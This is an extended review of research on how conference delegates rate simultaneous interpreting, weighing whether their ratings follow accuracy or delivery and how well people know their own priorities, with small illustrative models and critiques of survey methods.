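According to the checking view, users mean what they say about their priorities, but their ratings don't reliably measure whether the output meets them. This view starts from Gile's point that delegates can judge an interpretation's packaging better than its fidelity.

Miriam Shlesinger, another interpreting researcher, warned that smooth delivery can make an interpretation seem excellent when much of the message is distorted or missing, according to Kurz. In *Quality in simultaneous interpreting* (1997), Shlesinger suggested that researchers compare what interpreters say with what speakers said and study the effect on users, which would provide evidence that ratings alone do not.

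### Blaming the interpreter

If a speaker rambles, a faithful interpretation will ramble too, and only someone who follows the original can tell who is at fault. In 1992 Ng played recordings of students interpreting from English into Japanese to ten native Japanese speakers and asked for their general impressions. All ten were concerned with whether the interpreters had understood the message, so they seem to have cared about accuracy even without being given a list of criteria. They criticised the interpreters for being obscure and never blamed the speaker. The interpreters may have been at fault, since they were students working into a foreign language, but the listeners couldn't have known that from the interpretation alone.

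Kurz says Moser's survey confirmed that some users blame the interpreter when a speaker is unclear, although she also describes his findings as somewhat different from Ng's. At Vuorikoski's Finnish seminars, complaints about the interpreting often concerned things the interpreters couldn't control, many of which involved the speaker's talk.

Cheung, who studies interpreting in Hong Kong, produced this kind of blame in an experiment. In *Scapegoating the interpreter for listeners' dissatisfaction with their level of understanding* (2015), Cantonese speakers listened to an interpreter with a foreign accent and then took a comprehension test. Some saw their real scores, while others saw scores that Cheung had raised or lowered by two points. Those with lowered scores rated the interpretation significantly differently from those who saw their real scores, but raised scores made no significant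 difference. Cheung concludes that the listeners with lowered scores made the interpreter a scapegoat. A bad score is some evidence of bad interpreting, so they had some reason to blame the interpreter, but by the same reasoning the raised scores should have improved the ratings.

### A model of the rating

In *Fidelity Assessment in Consecutive Interpretation*, Gile calls quality "a subjectively weighted sum of a number of components", with each component taken as the assessor perceives it. A small model shows how much the sum depends on that perception.

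Let *A* be the real accuracy of an interpretation and *D* the quality of its delivery, both out of 10. Let *c* be the share of the accuracy that the listener can check. If she judges the rest by its delivery, much as Gile described, the accuracy she perceives, *P*, mixes the two:

*P* = *cA* + (1 − *c*)*D*

Now let *w* be the weight that she sincerely gives accuracy, which leaves 1 − *w* for delivery. She applies these weights honestly, but she has to apply them to the accuracy she perceives. Her overall rating is

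*R* = *wP* + (1 − *w*)*D*

and replacing *P* with the first formula gives

*R* = *wcA* + (1 − *wc*)*D*

So the effective weight of accuracy is *wc*, which is smaller than *w* unless she can check everything. Suppose she puts 80% of the weight on accuracy and can check a quarter of it. Accuracy then has an effective weight of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and delivery has 0.8, the reverse of what she intended. Here is how she would rate two invented interpretations:

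| | Accurate but halting | Fluent but faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy (*A*) | 9 | 5 |
| Delivery (*D*) | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy she perceives (*P*) | 5.25 | 8.0 |
| Score by her stated weights | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Rating she gives (*R*) | 5.0 | 8.2 |

She would have to check about 70% of the accuracy before she rated the accurate interpretation higher. Caring more about accuracy wouldn't help her much. Even if she gave delivery no weight, she would rate the faulty interpretation 8.0 and the accurate one 5.25, because those are the accuracy levels she perceives.

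This is only an illustration, and the reversal depends on how she judges the part she can't check. In the model, she guesses it from the delivery. If she instead assumed that professional interpreters usually deserve about 7 for accuracy, however they sound, the accurate interpretation would get 6.8 and the faulty one 7.0, nearly a tie. Accuracy would still have an effective weight of only 0.2, but delivery would also have a weight of 0.2, as she intended. Being unable to check accuracy therefore explains why mistakes have little effect on ratings. To explain why hesitation lowers ratings so much, we also have to assume that listeners treat it as a sign of mistakes.

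Users may be sensible to judge accuracy by delivery, because an interpreter who is losing track of the speech will often hesitate. An experimenter who adds hesitations to a correct text deliberately breaks that connection. This model of how users rate interpreting also leaves out any help that good delivery gives them in understanding the speech.

The model also simplifies by averaging weighted scores, so each lost point of accuracy lowers the rating by the same amount, with no threshold beyond which ratings fall sharply. But a listener who catches one absurd mistake may stop trusting everything else. Pöchhacker, whom Kurz quotes, thought researchers needed delegates' own responses to find the point at which problems reach "critical mass" and lead to bad marks.

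We can't tell from overall ratings whether the checking view or the delivery view is right, because only the product *wc* appears in the last formula. Someone who can check everything but gives accuracy a weight of just 0.2 would give the same overall ratings as the listener in the table. But if the delivery got worse, the listener's accuracy scores would fall, while the other person's would stay the same.

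Garzone's participants resemble the listener in the table. Their fidelity scores fell about 77% as far as their fluency scores, which puts *c* at roughly 0.23 if fluency stands for delivery. In Collados Aís's test with 18 people, the accuracy score among those who heard the lively version first fell only about 5% as far as the intonation score, which puts *c* at about 0.95. Their overall rating still fell half as far as the intonation score. The model can fit this only if *w* is close to 0.5, so these people cared directly about intonation and hardly used it to guess at accuracy.

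The checking view explains Garzone's result much better than it explains this one. Hesitation may sound like trouble with the translation, while a flat voice sounds more like boredom. But in Collados Aís's 1998 experiment a flat voice lowered the accuracy scores, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

### What people miss when they have the original

Gile's experiments cast doubt on whether people with access to the original can check everything. In the first, an interpreter listened to a French speech of less than two minutes and then gave it in English to a class of students who understood both languages very well. The students still missed errors, including some that they called flagrant once Gile had pointed them out. Some of the students, and the speaker himself, also reported errors that the interpreter hadn't made.

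Gile thinks memory is part of the reason listeners cannot check accuracy. People forget the exact wording of a sentence after a second or so and remember only its general meaning. Simultaneous interpreting is even harder to check, because the listener has to hold the original and the interpretation in mind at once. She can probably compare only a second or two of speech at a time, and she misses what comes next while she does it.

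Gile (1999), in *Variability in the perception of fidelity in simultaneous interpretation*, later asked 96 people to underline every error or omission in the same three minutes of interpreting. They were professional interpreters, students, translation teachers and other academics. The speaker talked in English about her work with street children in Vietnam, and an experienced interpreter put it into French. Some people received transcripts of both versions. Others had the original on paper and heard the French one sentence at a time.

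Participants marked between 0 and 33 errors. Professional interpreters marked 2.9 on average when they listened and 6.9 when they read, and doctoral students, who only read, marked 9.3. The counts had no clear connection with how faithful participants thought the interpretation was. Of the four who marked no errors and gave a score, three gave it 4 out of 5 and one gave it 5. A participant who marked twelve errors also gave it 5.

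The interpretation contained no glaring mistakes, so we can't conclude that people with the original would overlook a serious one. Some of the disagreement may also have been about what counts as an error. An interpreter may approve of an omission that makes a speech easier to follow, while someone else counts it as an error. That is a problem for the model, which is based on the assumption that each interpretation has one real level of accuracy.

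Some of the people who read the transcripts underlined a phrase, then erased the line after deciding that the problem was style. Gile suggests that assessors may struggle to separate fidelity from the quality of the language. If so, giving people more to check would only partly help them judge accuracy.

### One impression instead of several

Some researchers think listeners don't judge accuracy and delivery separately. Garzone suggested that criteria interfere with one another when people rate real interpreting. Emilia Iglesias Fernández of the University of Granada proposed that people process them "holistically, in clusters of features". De Gregoris builds on both and wants questionnaires to measure the "gestalt", or overall impression.

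On this account, a listener forms one impression of the interpreter and bases all ten scores on it. She may have no separate weights for accuracy and delivery until a researcher asks for them. If so, *w* describes little more than how she fills in a questionnaire.

Ng's interviews give this some support. About a week after the first session, she explained Japanese levels of politeness to her listeners, replayed parts of the recordings and asked how the interpreters had handled politeness. The listeners had trouble judging it on its own, and some began talking about fluency instead. Iglesias Fernández pooled earlier surveys in *Understanding variability in interpreting quality assessment* (2013) and also found that criteria overlapped. When users judged whether a voice was pleasant, they also considered fluency, intonation and diction.

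But nearly all of these criteria concern delivery. A listener who can't separate a pleasant voice from a fluent one could still know that a wrong date is a different kind of problem. The whole-impression account explains Garzone's result only if listeners also fail to judge content separately from delivery.

Both accounts predict that poor delivery will lower the accuracy score. On the checking view, though, a mistake in the content shouldn't make the interpreter sound less fluent, whereas if people form a single impression, a mistake they notice could lower the fluency score too.

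In an experiment published in 2007, Collados Aís and her colleagues in Granada made a control video of an interpretation and eleven altered versions, each with one criterion changed. According to De Gregoris, 164 law lecturers rated the videos, or about 14 per video if the researchers divided them evenly. Making the interpreter less fluent, with false starts and self-corrections, lowered the score for logical cohesion. Removing or reversing logical connectives also affected how fluent the interpreter seemed.

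This favours the whole-impression account, but not decisively. Listeners can notice a broken argument without the original speech, and wrong connectives may really make a speech harder to follow and so seem less fluent. The evidence would be stronger if listeners noticed a wrong date and then lowered the interpreter's score for fluency.

Both accounts can explain a result from the same experiment. The video with false starts scored 3 for correct transmission of the message, while the one in which the researchers had distorted the information scored 4.33. The lecturers evidently took hesitations as a sign of inaccuracy and mostly missed the distortions.

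A better way to tell the two explanations apart is to make accuracy easy to check. If people rely on delivery because they can't check accuracy, delivery should then affect their accuracy ratings less. If they instead form one overall impression, much of the effect should remain.

Psychologists have found spillover even when people could observe what they were rating. For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with a lecturer who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Of the 118 undergraduates who took part, those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. They could see and hear all of these things, so an inability to check can't explain the difference.

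However, a halo effect on accents doesn't show that listeners with a transcript would still misjudge whether an interpreter said fifteen or fifty. Unlike the number, an accent's appeal is a matter of taste, and people may actually like an accent more when they like the speaker.

Comparing two interpretations may strengthen this kind of effect. In *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, people's ratings of individual attributes shifted along with their ratings of an option's overall value. The shifts were larger when some attributes favored one option and some favored the other. A listener faces the same conflict when she compares a lively interpretation that has mistakes with a dull one that has none. If she prefers the lively one, she might come to think it was more accurate too, even if she had some evidence against it.

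### Listeners who need the interpreter less

Cheung's *Listeners' perception of the quality of simultaneous interpreting* (2022) compared people who depended on the interpreter to different degrees. Two groups of native Cantonese speakers from Hong Kong heard the same recorded Cantonese interpretation, delivered in a foreign accent. The original speech was in Russian for one group and in English for the other, and many people in Hong Kong understand English. When they listened on site, the group with the Russian speech rated the interpretation more favourably.

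It is hard to say whether this supports the checking view. People who understood the original should have rated the interpretation higher than the others did if it was more accurate than its accent suggested, and lower if it had serious mistakes. A single interpretation isn't enough to tell which was the case. Cheung suggests that people who depend more on an interpreter think better of the interpreting, and someone who couldn't follow without it may well forgive an accent.

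Cheung found no significant difference between the groups when he repeated the experiment remotely. Listeners could not hear the original speech in this version, so the English group could no longer check the interpretation against it. That fits the checking view, but the English group may also have felt more dependent on the interpreter without any English in the background. Cheung also mentions other possible reasons, including negative feelings about online learning.

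Listeners' beliefs about the interpreter also affect how they judge the interpretation. In *Interpreters' perceived characteristics and perception of quality in interpreting*, Cheung showed two groups of Mandarin speakers a video of a speech by President Obama with the same Mandarin interpretation. One group saw a photograph of a Chinese-looking man beside the video, and the other saw a photograph of a man who didn't look Chinese. The groups judged the interpretation differently, although its accuracy and delivery were identical.

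### Whether people know their own weights

The checking view also depends on people knowing how much they care about accuracy. The students in the halo experiment had little idea what had influenced them. Those who saw the cold lecturer thought his accent and manner had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of both. Nisbett and Wilson argued more generally in the same year that people often can't observe why they made a judgement, and give a plausible reason instead. In one of their examples, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

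Few people would think of position as a reason to choose stockings, so this was a hard test. People might do better with ordinary decisions, such as which home to rent. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people made choices and then described how they had made them. The researchers compared these descriptions with the process that best fitted the choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), a study of whether language models can describe their own decisions, cites this work as evidence that people can sometimes explain theirs accurately.

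A thesis by Farber (2026) is less encouraging. 471 people each made 27 choices between two foods that varied on nine attributes, and also ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with the 11% or so expected from picking at random. But 27 choices are not many for estimating which of nine attributes matters most to one person, so some people whose rankings seemed wrong may have been right.

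If people are this unsure of their own priorities even when they can see every attribute, then being unable to check accuracy can't fully explain why listeners' ratings differ from their stated priorities. With a transcript, listeners' ratings would probably follow real accuracy more closely, but listeners might still give accuracy more or less weight than they said they would.

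## Does the mismatch survive repetition and better measurement?

Most of the evidence for a mismatch comes from small experiments. When Collados Aís repeated her 1998 experiment on monotonous intonation, she couldn't confirm her best-known result. But the repeat produced some of the strongest evidence that hesitant delivery lowers accuracy ratings.

### Eleven criteria, one at a time

The repetition was part of the Granada group's larger 2007 study. In that study, 164 law lecturers rated the control video and its eleven altered versions, and 197 law lecturers said how important each criterion was. According to De Gregoris, the two sets of lecturers were comparable but not necessarily the same people.

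The researchers made one change to each altered video. To spoil the delivery, they flattened the intonation, made the voice nasal, blurred the diction, gave the interpreter a German accent, or added false starts and self-corrections. To spoil the content and language, they distorted some information, left some out, broke the logical connectives, replaced legal terms with everyday words, or added grammar mistakes that German speakers often make in Spanish. In the last video, they altered the style.

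The lecturers noticed all the faults of delivery but had trouble noticing the others. Among the videos with faults of content or language, the one with broken connectives got the lowest score, which makes sense because a listener can spot a broken argument without the original speech. The video with the altered style scored higher than the control.

The distorted video scored 4.33 for accuracy and the halting one scored 3. Although only about 14 people rated each video, that gap of 1.33 points is unlikely to be luck. In later specialist ratings published by Collados Aís, individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9. With that much spread, two groups of 14 would differ by more than 0.7 points by luck only about one time in twenty. De Gregoris doesn't give the control video's accuracy score, so we can't tell how much the hesitations or the distortions lowered the scores.

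The intonation result is harder to interpret. De Gregoris reports that intonation, like the other features of delivery, influenced how the lecturers saw overall quality, while Collados Aís writes that the repetition didn't corroborate the 1998 findings. Both may be right, because the flat voice lowered every score in 1998, including those for accuracy and reliability, but may have lowered only the overall score in 2007, and only a little.

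Collados Aís noticed that intonation scored poorly in all the videos, including the control. If the control already sounded rather flat, a flatter version had less room to score lower. In discussion groups, users also seemed to expect some monotony from interpreters, so they may reward a lively voice more than they punish a dull one. The large difference in 1998 may also have been partly luck.

She mentions another analysis, from 2010, that partly supports the stated-priority view. People from the sciences said they cared less about intonation than people from the humanities did, and intonation also influenced their ratings less. Gile had suspected this of scientists and engineers. So even if everyone underrates intonation, people who say they care more about it seem to react to it more.

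### Hearing the flat version first or second

The test with 18 people, first published in *Evaluación de la calidad en interpretación simultánea* (2008), measured how much the order of listening matters. Ten language lecturers and eight final-year interpreting students watched a German speech twice with the same interpretation, delivered once in a lively way and once monotonously. The table shows how many points lower the monotonous version scored on a five-point scale.

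| What they scored | Lively version first | Monotonous version first |
|---|---|---|
| Intonation | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Professionalism | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| Overall quality | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| Interpreter's attitude | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| Reliability | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Logical cohesion | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.00 |

(The published figures for pleasant voice contradict one another, so the table omits them.)

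If each group had nine people, the 0.17 for accuracy means that those who heard the lively version first took off about one and a half points in total. The listeners taught languages or were about to become interpreters, so they may have been unusually good at judging the words separately from the voice.

For a delegate who hears only one interpreter, 0.78 is the better estimate of the overall loss, because the other 0.78 in the first column comes from hearing the monotone right after something better.

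The order also changed how people saw the lively interpreter. Listeners mentioned neutrality eight times when they heard her first, but never when they heard her after the monotone one. In the second case she seemed interested or enthusiastic by contrast, but her professionalism score was 0.44 lower. Collados Aís suggests that listeners may slightly distrust an interpreter who sounds too involved.

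In a follow-up, she had 18 people rate the same pair of recordings and two real interpretations from the European Parliament, which specialists had judged the most and least monotonous of 30. In the first pair, the lively version scored 4.05 overall and the flat one 2.84. The Parliament interpretations scored 3.92 and 3.26, but they differed in wording as well as intonation, so only the first pair's gap of 1.21 shows how much the flat voice lowered the rating.

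In both of these studies, each person heard both the lively and the flat version, which made the difference easy to notice and the purpose of the test easy to guess. Experiments where each person hears only one version have given mixed results. The one with by far the most raters, by Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger, found a difference of only 0.16 points. A flat voice probably lowers ratings, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

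The evidence on hesitation is more consistent. In both Garzone's pilot and the 2007 study, an interpretation with halting delivery got a low accuracy score that its content didn't deserve.

### Asking about intonation alone

The mismatch also depends on people giving intonation a low priority. But the 15 Jaén lecturers whom Collados Aís asked only about intonation didn't treat it as minor. On average, they scored a monotone's influence on their bad ratings of an interpretation at 3.47 out of 5, and a lively voice's influence on their good ratings at 3.93. Nobody chose the lowest mark for either.

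They also predicted that a monotone might lower other scores, and when she asked which ones, they put cohesion first (3.60) and accuracy second (3.53). They were most annoyed that monotonous interpreters don't separate one sentence from the next. They said a monotone bored them (3.92), tired them (3.69) and made them work harder (3.50), but they were less inclined to say it made the speech difficult to understand (2.64).

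Collados Aís concludes that people rate intonation very differently when they consider it by itself. But its score of 3.47 is only a little above the middle of a five-point scale, and Kurz's delegates rated a pleasant voice at about the middle of her four-point scale, so the two results are fairly similar. If another group answered the same questions about accuracy alone, they might give it 4.8, and the gap between accuracy and intonation would be as wide as before. The Granada researchers also collected separate questionnaires on the other criteria, so they could make this comparison.

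### Importance scores are not weights

De Gregoris counts Mack and Cattaruzza's survey among the studies in which people rated the delivery they heard higher than they rated delivery's importance. Terminology showed the opposite pattern, with 4.5 for importance and 3.8 for the interpreting people had heard. The lower score doesn't mean that terminology mattered less to them once they were listening.

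An invented example shows why we can't infer weights from these averages. Five delegates give terminology an average of 3.8, and the last two columns show two sets of overall scores they might have given.

| Delegate | Terminology | Overall, case 1 | Overall, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

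In case 1, a delegate who scores terminology one point higher also gives one more point overall. In case 2, the two scores have almost no connection. Both cases have the same averages, so comparing averages can't distinguish them. Mack and Cattaruzza's six criteria, as De Gregoris lists them, don't include an overall score, so the replies they collected can't yield any weights.

A property can also matter a great deal but explain little of the difference between ratings, because it hardly varies. Most car buyers care more about brakes than colour, but if every car in the showroom has good brakes, they may choose by colour. Among well-trained interpreters, accuracy may vary less than delivery. Delivery would then explain most of the difference between good and very good ratings, even if listeners are right that accuracy matters most to them and would mark an interpreter down more for a disastrous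 mistranslation than for any monotone.

### The argument over questionnaires

Researchers also disagree about how to measure stated priorities. In *Looking quality research in the eye*, Chiaro and Nocella argue that most surveys of interpreting quality use poor methods, and they defend their own survey of 286 interpreters. They were replying to Pöchhacker, who had defended Bühler's and Kurz's surveys after Chiaro and Nocella criticized them.

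One complaint is about averaging. Kurz converted the answers on her four-step scale to the numbers 4 to 1 so that she could average them, which assumes that the steps are equally large. Pöchhacker agrees that this was a mistake, but adds that Bühler, whom Chiaro and Nocella accused of the same mistake, had published percentages.

The percentages for Kurz's doctors show when the mistake matters:

| Criterion | Highly important | Important | Total |
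|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 7% | 91% |
| Completeness | 37% | 35% | 72% |
| Fluency | 30% | 48% | 78% |
| Pleasant voice | 17% | 44% | 61% |

More doctors rated completeness "highly important" than gave fluency that rating, but more rated fluency at least "important" than did so for completeness. Their order therefore depends on how much more "highly important" should count than "important", which nobody knows. The averages of 3.0 and 2.9 don't show this. Accuracy ranks above a pleasant voice on both measures.

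Pöchhacker then used the Kruskal-Wallis test to compare Kurz's three audiences. This test uses the order of the answers but not the distances between them. The audiences differed significantly on fluency, cohesion, completeness, grammar and terminology, but not on accuracy, voice or accent. He also ran the standard test for comparing averages, which found four of the same five differences, and the answers about grammar didn't meet its requirements. So using averages was wrong in principle but had little effect on Kurz's conclusions.

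Chiaro and Nocella object that Pöchhacker had no hypothesis and was looking for anything significant. The worry is reasonable, since anyone who runs enough tests will eventually find something by chance. But all five differences were significant at the 1% level, and the chance of even one false positive in eight such tests is about 8%.

Their criticism of the answer scale is more relevant to the mismatch. Two of the scale's four answers mean the criterion is important and none is neutral, so people can easily rate every criterion as important. Chiaro and Nocella therefore made interpreters rank nine criteria from most to least important. Pöchhacker replies that ranking nine items takes 36 mental comparisons, and cites evidence that more than five or six items may be too many to rank reliably. He also points out that Chiaro and Nocella's reasoning is circular, since they concluded that interpreters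 don't consider all the criteria equally important after using a web form that didn't allow ties.

Rankings also give only the order of a user's priorities, not how much each one matters to her, so a ranking alone can't show that a rating is inconsistent. A delegate who ranks intonation eighth out of ten may think it trivial, or may think all ten criteria are vital. Taking two points off for a monotone would contradict her ranking only if she thinks intonation is trivial.

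Pöchhacker recommends asking people to rate every criterion and then rank the top three to five. He also describes how Gourevich and Mateeff, in 1989, asked 50 interpreters which of two criteria mattered more, using 28 cards to cover every possible pair of eight criteria. The interpreters put correctness and usefulness above features of the voice, much as respondents did in surveys that used ratings or rankings. The broad order of stated priorities therefore doesn't depend on the type of question. But none of these methods measures how much accuracy people would give up for a better voice, and a weight has to reflect that trade-off.

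The samples are weak on both sides of the argument. Chiaro and Nocella emailed about 1,000 interpreters through mailing lists, and they admit they don't know who received the invitation. They also point out that about half of Moser's interviews were with speakers, and that nobody knows how the interviewers chose people. Pöchhacker reports that Mack and Cattaruzza got back 80 to 90% of their questionnaires at meetings where participants knew about the survey in advance, but only about 25% elsewhere. People who fill in an unexpected form may well have stronger opinions about the interpreting than those who throw it away.

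Chiaro and Nocella think users can't judge fidelity, so they surveyed interpreters instead. That view casts doubt on users' accuracy ratings, but it is a poor reason to ignore users' priorities.

### The same person's priorities and ratings

Averages can also create a mismatch that no individual shows. Suppose eight out of ten delegates say that the interpreter's voice doesn't matter and two say it is essential. When they all hear a monotonous interpreter, the eight ignore the voice and the other two each take off four points. The group's average priority for voice is low, but its average rating falls by 0.8 points. A researcher would report a mismatch, although all ten delegates rated the interpreter in line with their stated priorities. The 2007 study can't rule this out, because it compared the average priorities of one set of lecturers with the average ratings of another.

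Pradas Macías and Sánchez Santa-Bárbara did link each person's answers before and after listening, by asking for the last five digits of their phone number. They tested 54 trainee interpreters and 62 politics and sociology students, whom they call laypersons. The students listened through headphones to two or three minutes of a German politician's speech to the European Parliament, interpreted into Spanish, in either the real or the lowered voice. They then scored the interpreter and the interpretation on 27 seven-point scales and gave an overall mark out of 10. The trainees gave the real-voice version an average of 8.09, and the laypersons gave it 7.07.

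Only five expectations had a significant correlation with the overall mark:

| Group | What they expected of interpreters | Correlation with overall mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | Being confident | 0.35 |
| Trainees | Having specialised knowledge | 0.32 |
| Trainees | Going unnoticed | −0.32 |
| Trainees | Speaking fast | −0.32 |
| Laypersons | Having a monotonous intonation | −0.34 |

Even the strongest of these five correlations accounts for only about 12% of the differences in overall marks, and all five may be due to chance. The researchers describe an expectations questionnaire with 27 items, but their results table has 41. If they tested every item in both groups at the usual 5% level, they would expect 2.7 significant correlations by chance from 27 items, or 4.1 from 41. If the tests were independent, 41 items would produce five or more by chance about two times in five.

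These correlations also couldn't have tested the stated-priority view properly, because the expectations were forecasts rather than priorities. Besides, a student who cares about accuracy should rate accurate interpreters higher than inaccurate ones, but has no reason to rate everyone higher or lower. The students had only one interpretation to judge, so those who cared most about accuracy couldn't show that preference in their ratings.

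The researchers based their claim that form matters more than content on how well the students' ratings on each criterion predicted the overall marks they gave. On a common scale, the group of ratings called "perception" had a coefficient of 0.49, about twice the 0.23 for the next strongest predictor, the interpreter's professional profile. "Perception" combined four judgements: whether the interpretation was easy to understand, easy to follow, coherent, and faithful to the original. Two of these are about content and the other two could depend on either content or delivery, so the strongest predictor gives little support to the claim about form.

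The coefficient for fluency was negative. Taken literally, this means that students who found the interpretation more fluent gave it lower overall marks when their other ratings were the same. More probably, the groups of ratings overlapped too much for the calculation to separate their effects, or the fluency scales ran in the wrong direction, since the questionnaire alternated which end was positive. In either case, we shouldn't treat these coefficients as the weights students gave to fluency, form and content.

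### What a sound test would need

A sound test would have the same people state their priorities and then rate many interpretations in which a researcher had varied accuracy, fluency and intonation separately. Real interpretations aren't enough, because a struggling interpreter may hesitate, sound flat and make mistakes at the same time. In the follow-up by Collados Aís, six specialists each rated 30 interpretations from the European Parliament. That is a good number of ratings, but researchers can't reliably work out how much each fault affected them if the faults occurred together.

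If each of the three properties is either good or spoiled, there are eight combinations. Let *A*, *F* and *I* stand for accuracy, fluency and intonation, each equal to 1 if good and 0 if spoiled. The researcher then uses regression to find the numbers that best fit one listener's overall ratings, *R*:

*R* = *b* + *w*<sub>A</sub>*A* + *w*<sub>F</sub>*F* + *w*<sub>I</sub>*I*

Here *b* is the predicted rating for an interpretation with all three faults, and each *w* is the effective weight of one property. If the listener hears every combination equally often, each weight is the difference between two average ratings. For example, if accurate interpretations average 4 out of 5 and those with mistakes average 3, her weight for accuracy is 1. If hesitation lowers the rating more when the intonation is also flat, the researcher can add a term for that combination.

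Eight ratings from one person would be too few. If her scores vary randomly by about 0.9 points, each weight will have a standard error of about 0.64, nearly as large as many of the effects in this section. With 32 ratings, the standard error falls to about 0.32. She would therefore have to rate dozens of short recordings, from different speeches so that she couldn't remember the content. Other listeners should hear them in a different order, since order made so much difference to the 18 people.

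The researcher should also ask listeners to state their priorities in points. Before listening, each person would say how many points she would take off for a wrong figure every minute, for example, or for a three-second pause in every other sentence. The researcher could then compare her answers with how much those faults actually lowered her ratings. If half the listeners also had a transcript, the same experiment would test the checking view.

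Psychologists have used regression in this way for decades, usually with written information about people such as patients or job applicants. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found that people tended to overstate how much they relied on minor information and understate how much they relied on the few most important pieces. If listeners do the same, a survey will make their priorities look more evenly spread than they are. But this wouldn't tell us whether accuracy or delivery dominates their ratings.

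In later experiments, people showed more insight into their own judgements. In work published in 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty showed participants sets of weights estimated from their own judgements and from other people's, and many could pick out their own. People may therefore recognise how they judge things even if they can't put it into numbers. But the participants could see all the information they were judging, which a delegate usually can't.

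## Does good delivery help listeners understand?

A lower rating for an interpreter with a dull delivery is fair if her listeners learned less from her. If they learned just as much, the lower rating reflects their taste or a mistaken belief that she got the speech wrong.

Suppose a speech makes 20 points. An interpreter with a flat voice conveys all of them, but a delegate takes in only 60%, or 12. A livelier interpreter omits three points, but the delegate takes in 80% of the other 17, or nearly 14. He learns more from the less complete interpretation, so he has good reason to rate it higher even if he cares only about content.

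But if the lively interpreter gets those three points wrong instead of leaving them out, the delegate also takes in two or three falsehoods, and the better he follows her, the more of them he will believe. Good delivery helps listeners understand the interpreter, which is useful only where the interpreter is right.

Researchers test whether delivery affects understanding by having people listen to the same words delivered in different ways and then answer questions about the speech.

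### A flat voice

A monotone is likely to be harder to follow, because speakers usually lower their pitch at the end of a sentence and change it to stress particular words. Without these cues, a listener has to work out the structure from the words alone. *The Effects of Intonation on Listeners’ Attention and Mandarin Chinese Simultaneous Interpreting* (Chuang, 2019) cites research in which people remembered even nonsense syllables better when they heard them with the melody of a sentence. Chuang also played 132 people in Taiwan two Mandarin passages at once, one in each ear, and found that lively intonation significantly improved their attention. But a delegate with headphones usually has only one voice to follow, so intonation may matter less.

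In *Intonation in the production and perception of simultaneous interpretation*, Shlesinger (1994) reported an early experiment on interpreters' intonation. She set out to identify its distinctive features and test how they together affect comprehension and recall. Testing the features together suits the question of whether interpreters are hard to follow, but it can't show which feature is responsible.

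Collados Aís also gave a comprehension test to the lecturers and interpreters who watched her three videos of a ten-minute speech. In *Efectos de la entonación monótona sobre la recuperación de la información*, she concludes that monotony reduced how much information they retrieved. But according to Chuang, the group that heard the monotonous delivery didn't score significantly differently from the two groups that heard lively delivery.

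Her versions had another weakness, because someone who tries to sound dull may also slow down, speak more quietly or pause in different places. The University of Vienna's *Subproject 3* would have had the same problem under its original plan, which was for an interpreter to repeat an existing interpretation once in a lively voice and once in a monotonous one. In *Does Intonation Matter?*, Holub (2010) instead took a single recording and digitally flattened its pitch, leaving everything else as it was. A panel of experts then checked the material.

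Chuang reports that Holub divided 49 economics students into two groups at a simulated conference. One group heard a German interpretation of a specialised English speech with its original intonation, and the other heard the same interpretation with its pitch flattened. Holub concludes that monotony can harm both comprehension and ratings. This is the most direct evidence that listeners have good reason to rate a monotonous interpreter somewhat lower.

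The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Chuang quotes Holub as finding a "strong tendency" for flat pitch to impede comprehension, and researchers often use that wording when a difference narrowly misses statistical significance. An edited voice may also sound artificial and distract listeners in a way that a bored interpreter's voice doesn't.

### Hesitation

Holub's colleague Sylvi Rennert studied fluency in the University of Vienna's *Subproject 2*. She hypothesized that people understand less when an interpreter pauses, hesitates and restarts. *The impact of fluency on the subjective assessment of interpreting quality* (Rennert, 2010) reports an experiment that found signs that listeners who thought an interpretation was more fluent also thought it more accurate. Those who believed they had understood more also seemed to rate the interpreter higher. Either link could run in both directions,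 since someone who likes an interpreter may assume they have understood her.

Holub and Rennert then combined their work and presented the results at a 2011 conference. They used four versions of the recording from Holub's experiment: the original, one with flat pitch, one with added pauses, repetitions and false starts, and one with both faults. According to Chuang, the added hesitations alone didn't lower listeners' test scores, although they may have left a worse impression of the interpreter. The flat pitch did lower scores, but listeners who heard it didn't think they had understood less.

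This suggests that ratings may be a poor guide to understanding. An interpreter who hesitates may get lower ratings even if her listeners miss no information. If she speaks in a monotone, they can miss information without noticing.

Rennert later tested fluency again for a chapter in *Solving the riddle of interpreting quality*, a collection edited by Barranco-Droege (2020). The editor describes her results as compatible with earlier evidence that delivery influences how people rate content. That fits the spillover in Garzone's pilot.

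### Real interpreting against a read-aloud transcript

Researchers who add faults to a recording may add more than delegates normally hear. Lenglet and Michaux (2020), in *The impact of simultaneous-interpreting prosody on comprehension*, avoided this risk by using the faults a real interpreter had produced. They took a French interpretation of a 20-minute German lecture and had the same interpreter read the transcript aloud. This second version had the same words but the delivery of a prepared speech.

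The real interpretation was more monotonous than the read version, and its speed was less regular. It had more silences, both short and long, and more pauses where the grammar didn't call for one. It also had more hesitations, while the read version had almost none.

The 87 listeners then answered comprehension questions, and their scores gave no significant evidence that the interpreter's natural delivery was harder to understand. Chuang describes a similar experiment that Lenglet reported in 2013, with 49 economics students and 30 translation students. It also found no significant difference in comprehension, although listeners associated fluency with quality.

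For ordinary interpreting by a competent professional, this is better evidence than an experiment with edited pitch. An interpreter often pauses to wait for the speaker or look for a word, and listeners may use that time to catch up. An experimenter who inserts silences elsewhere doesn't give them the same chance.

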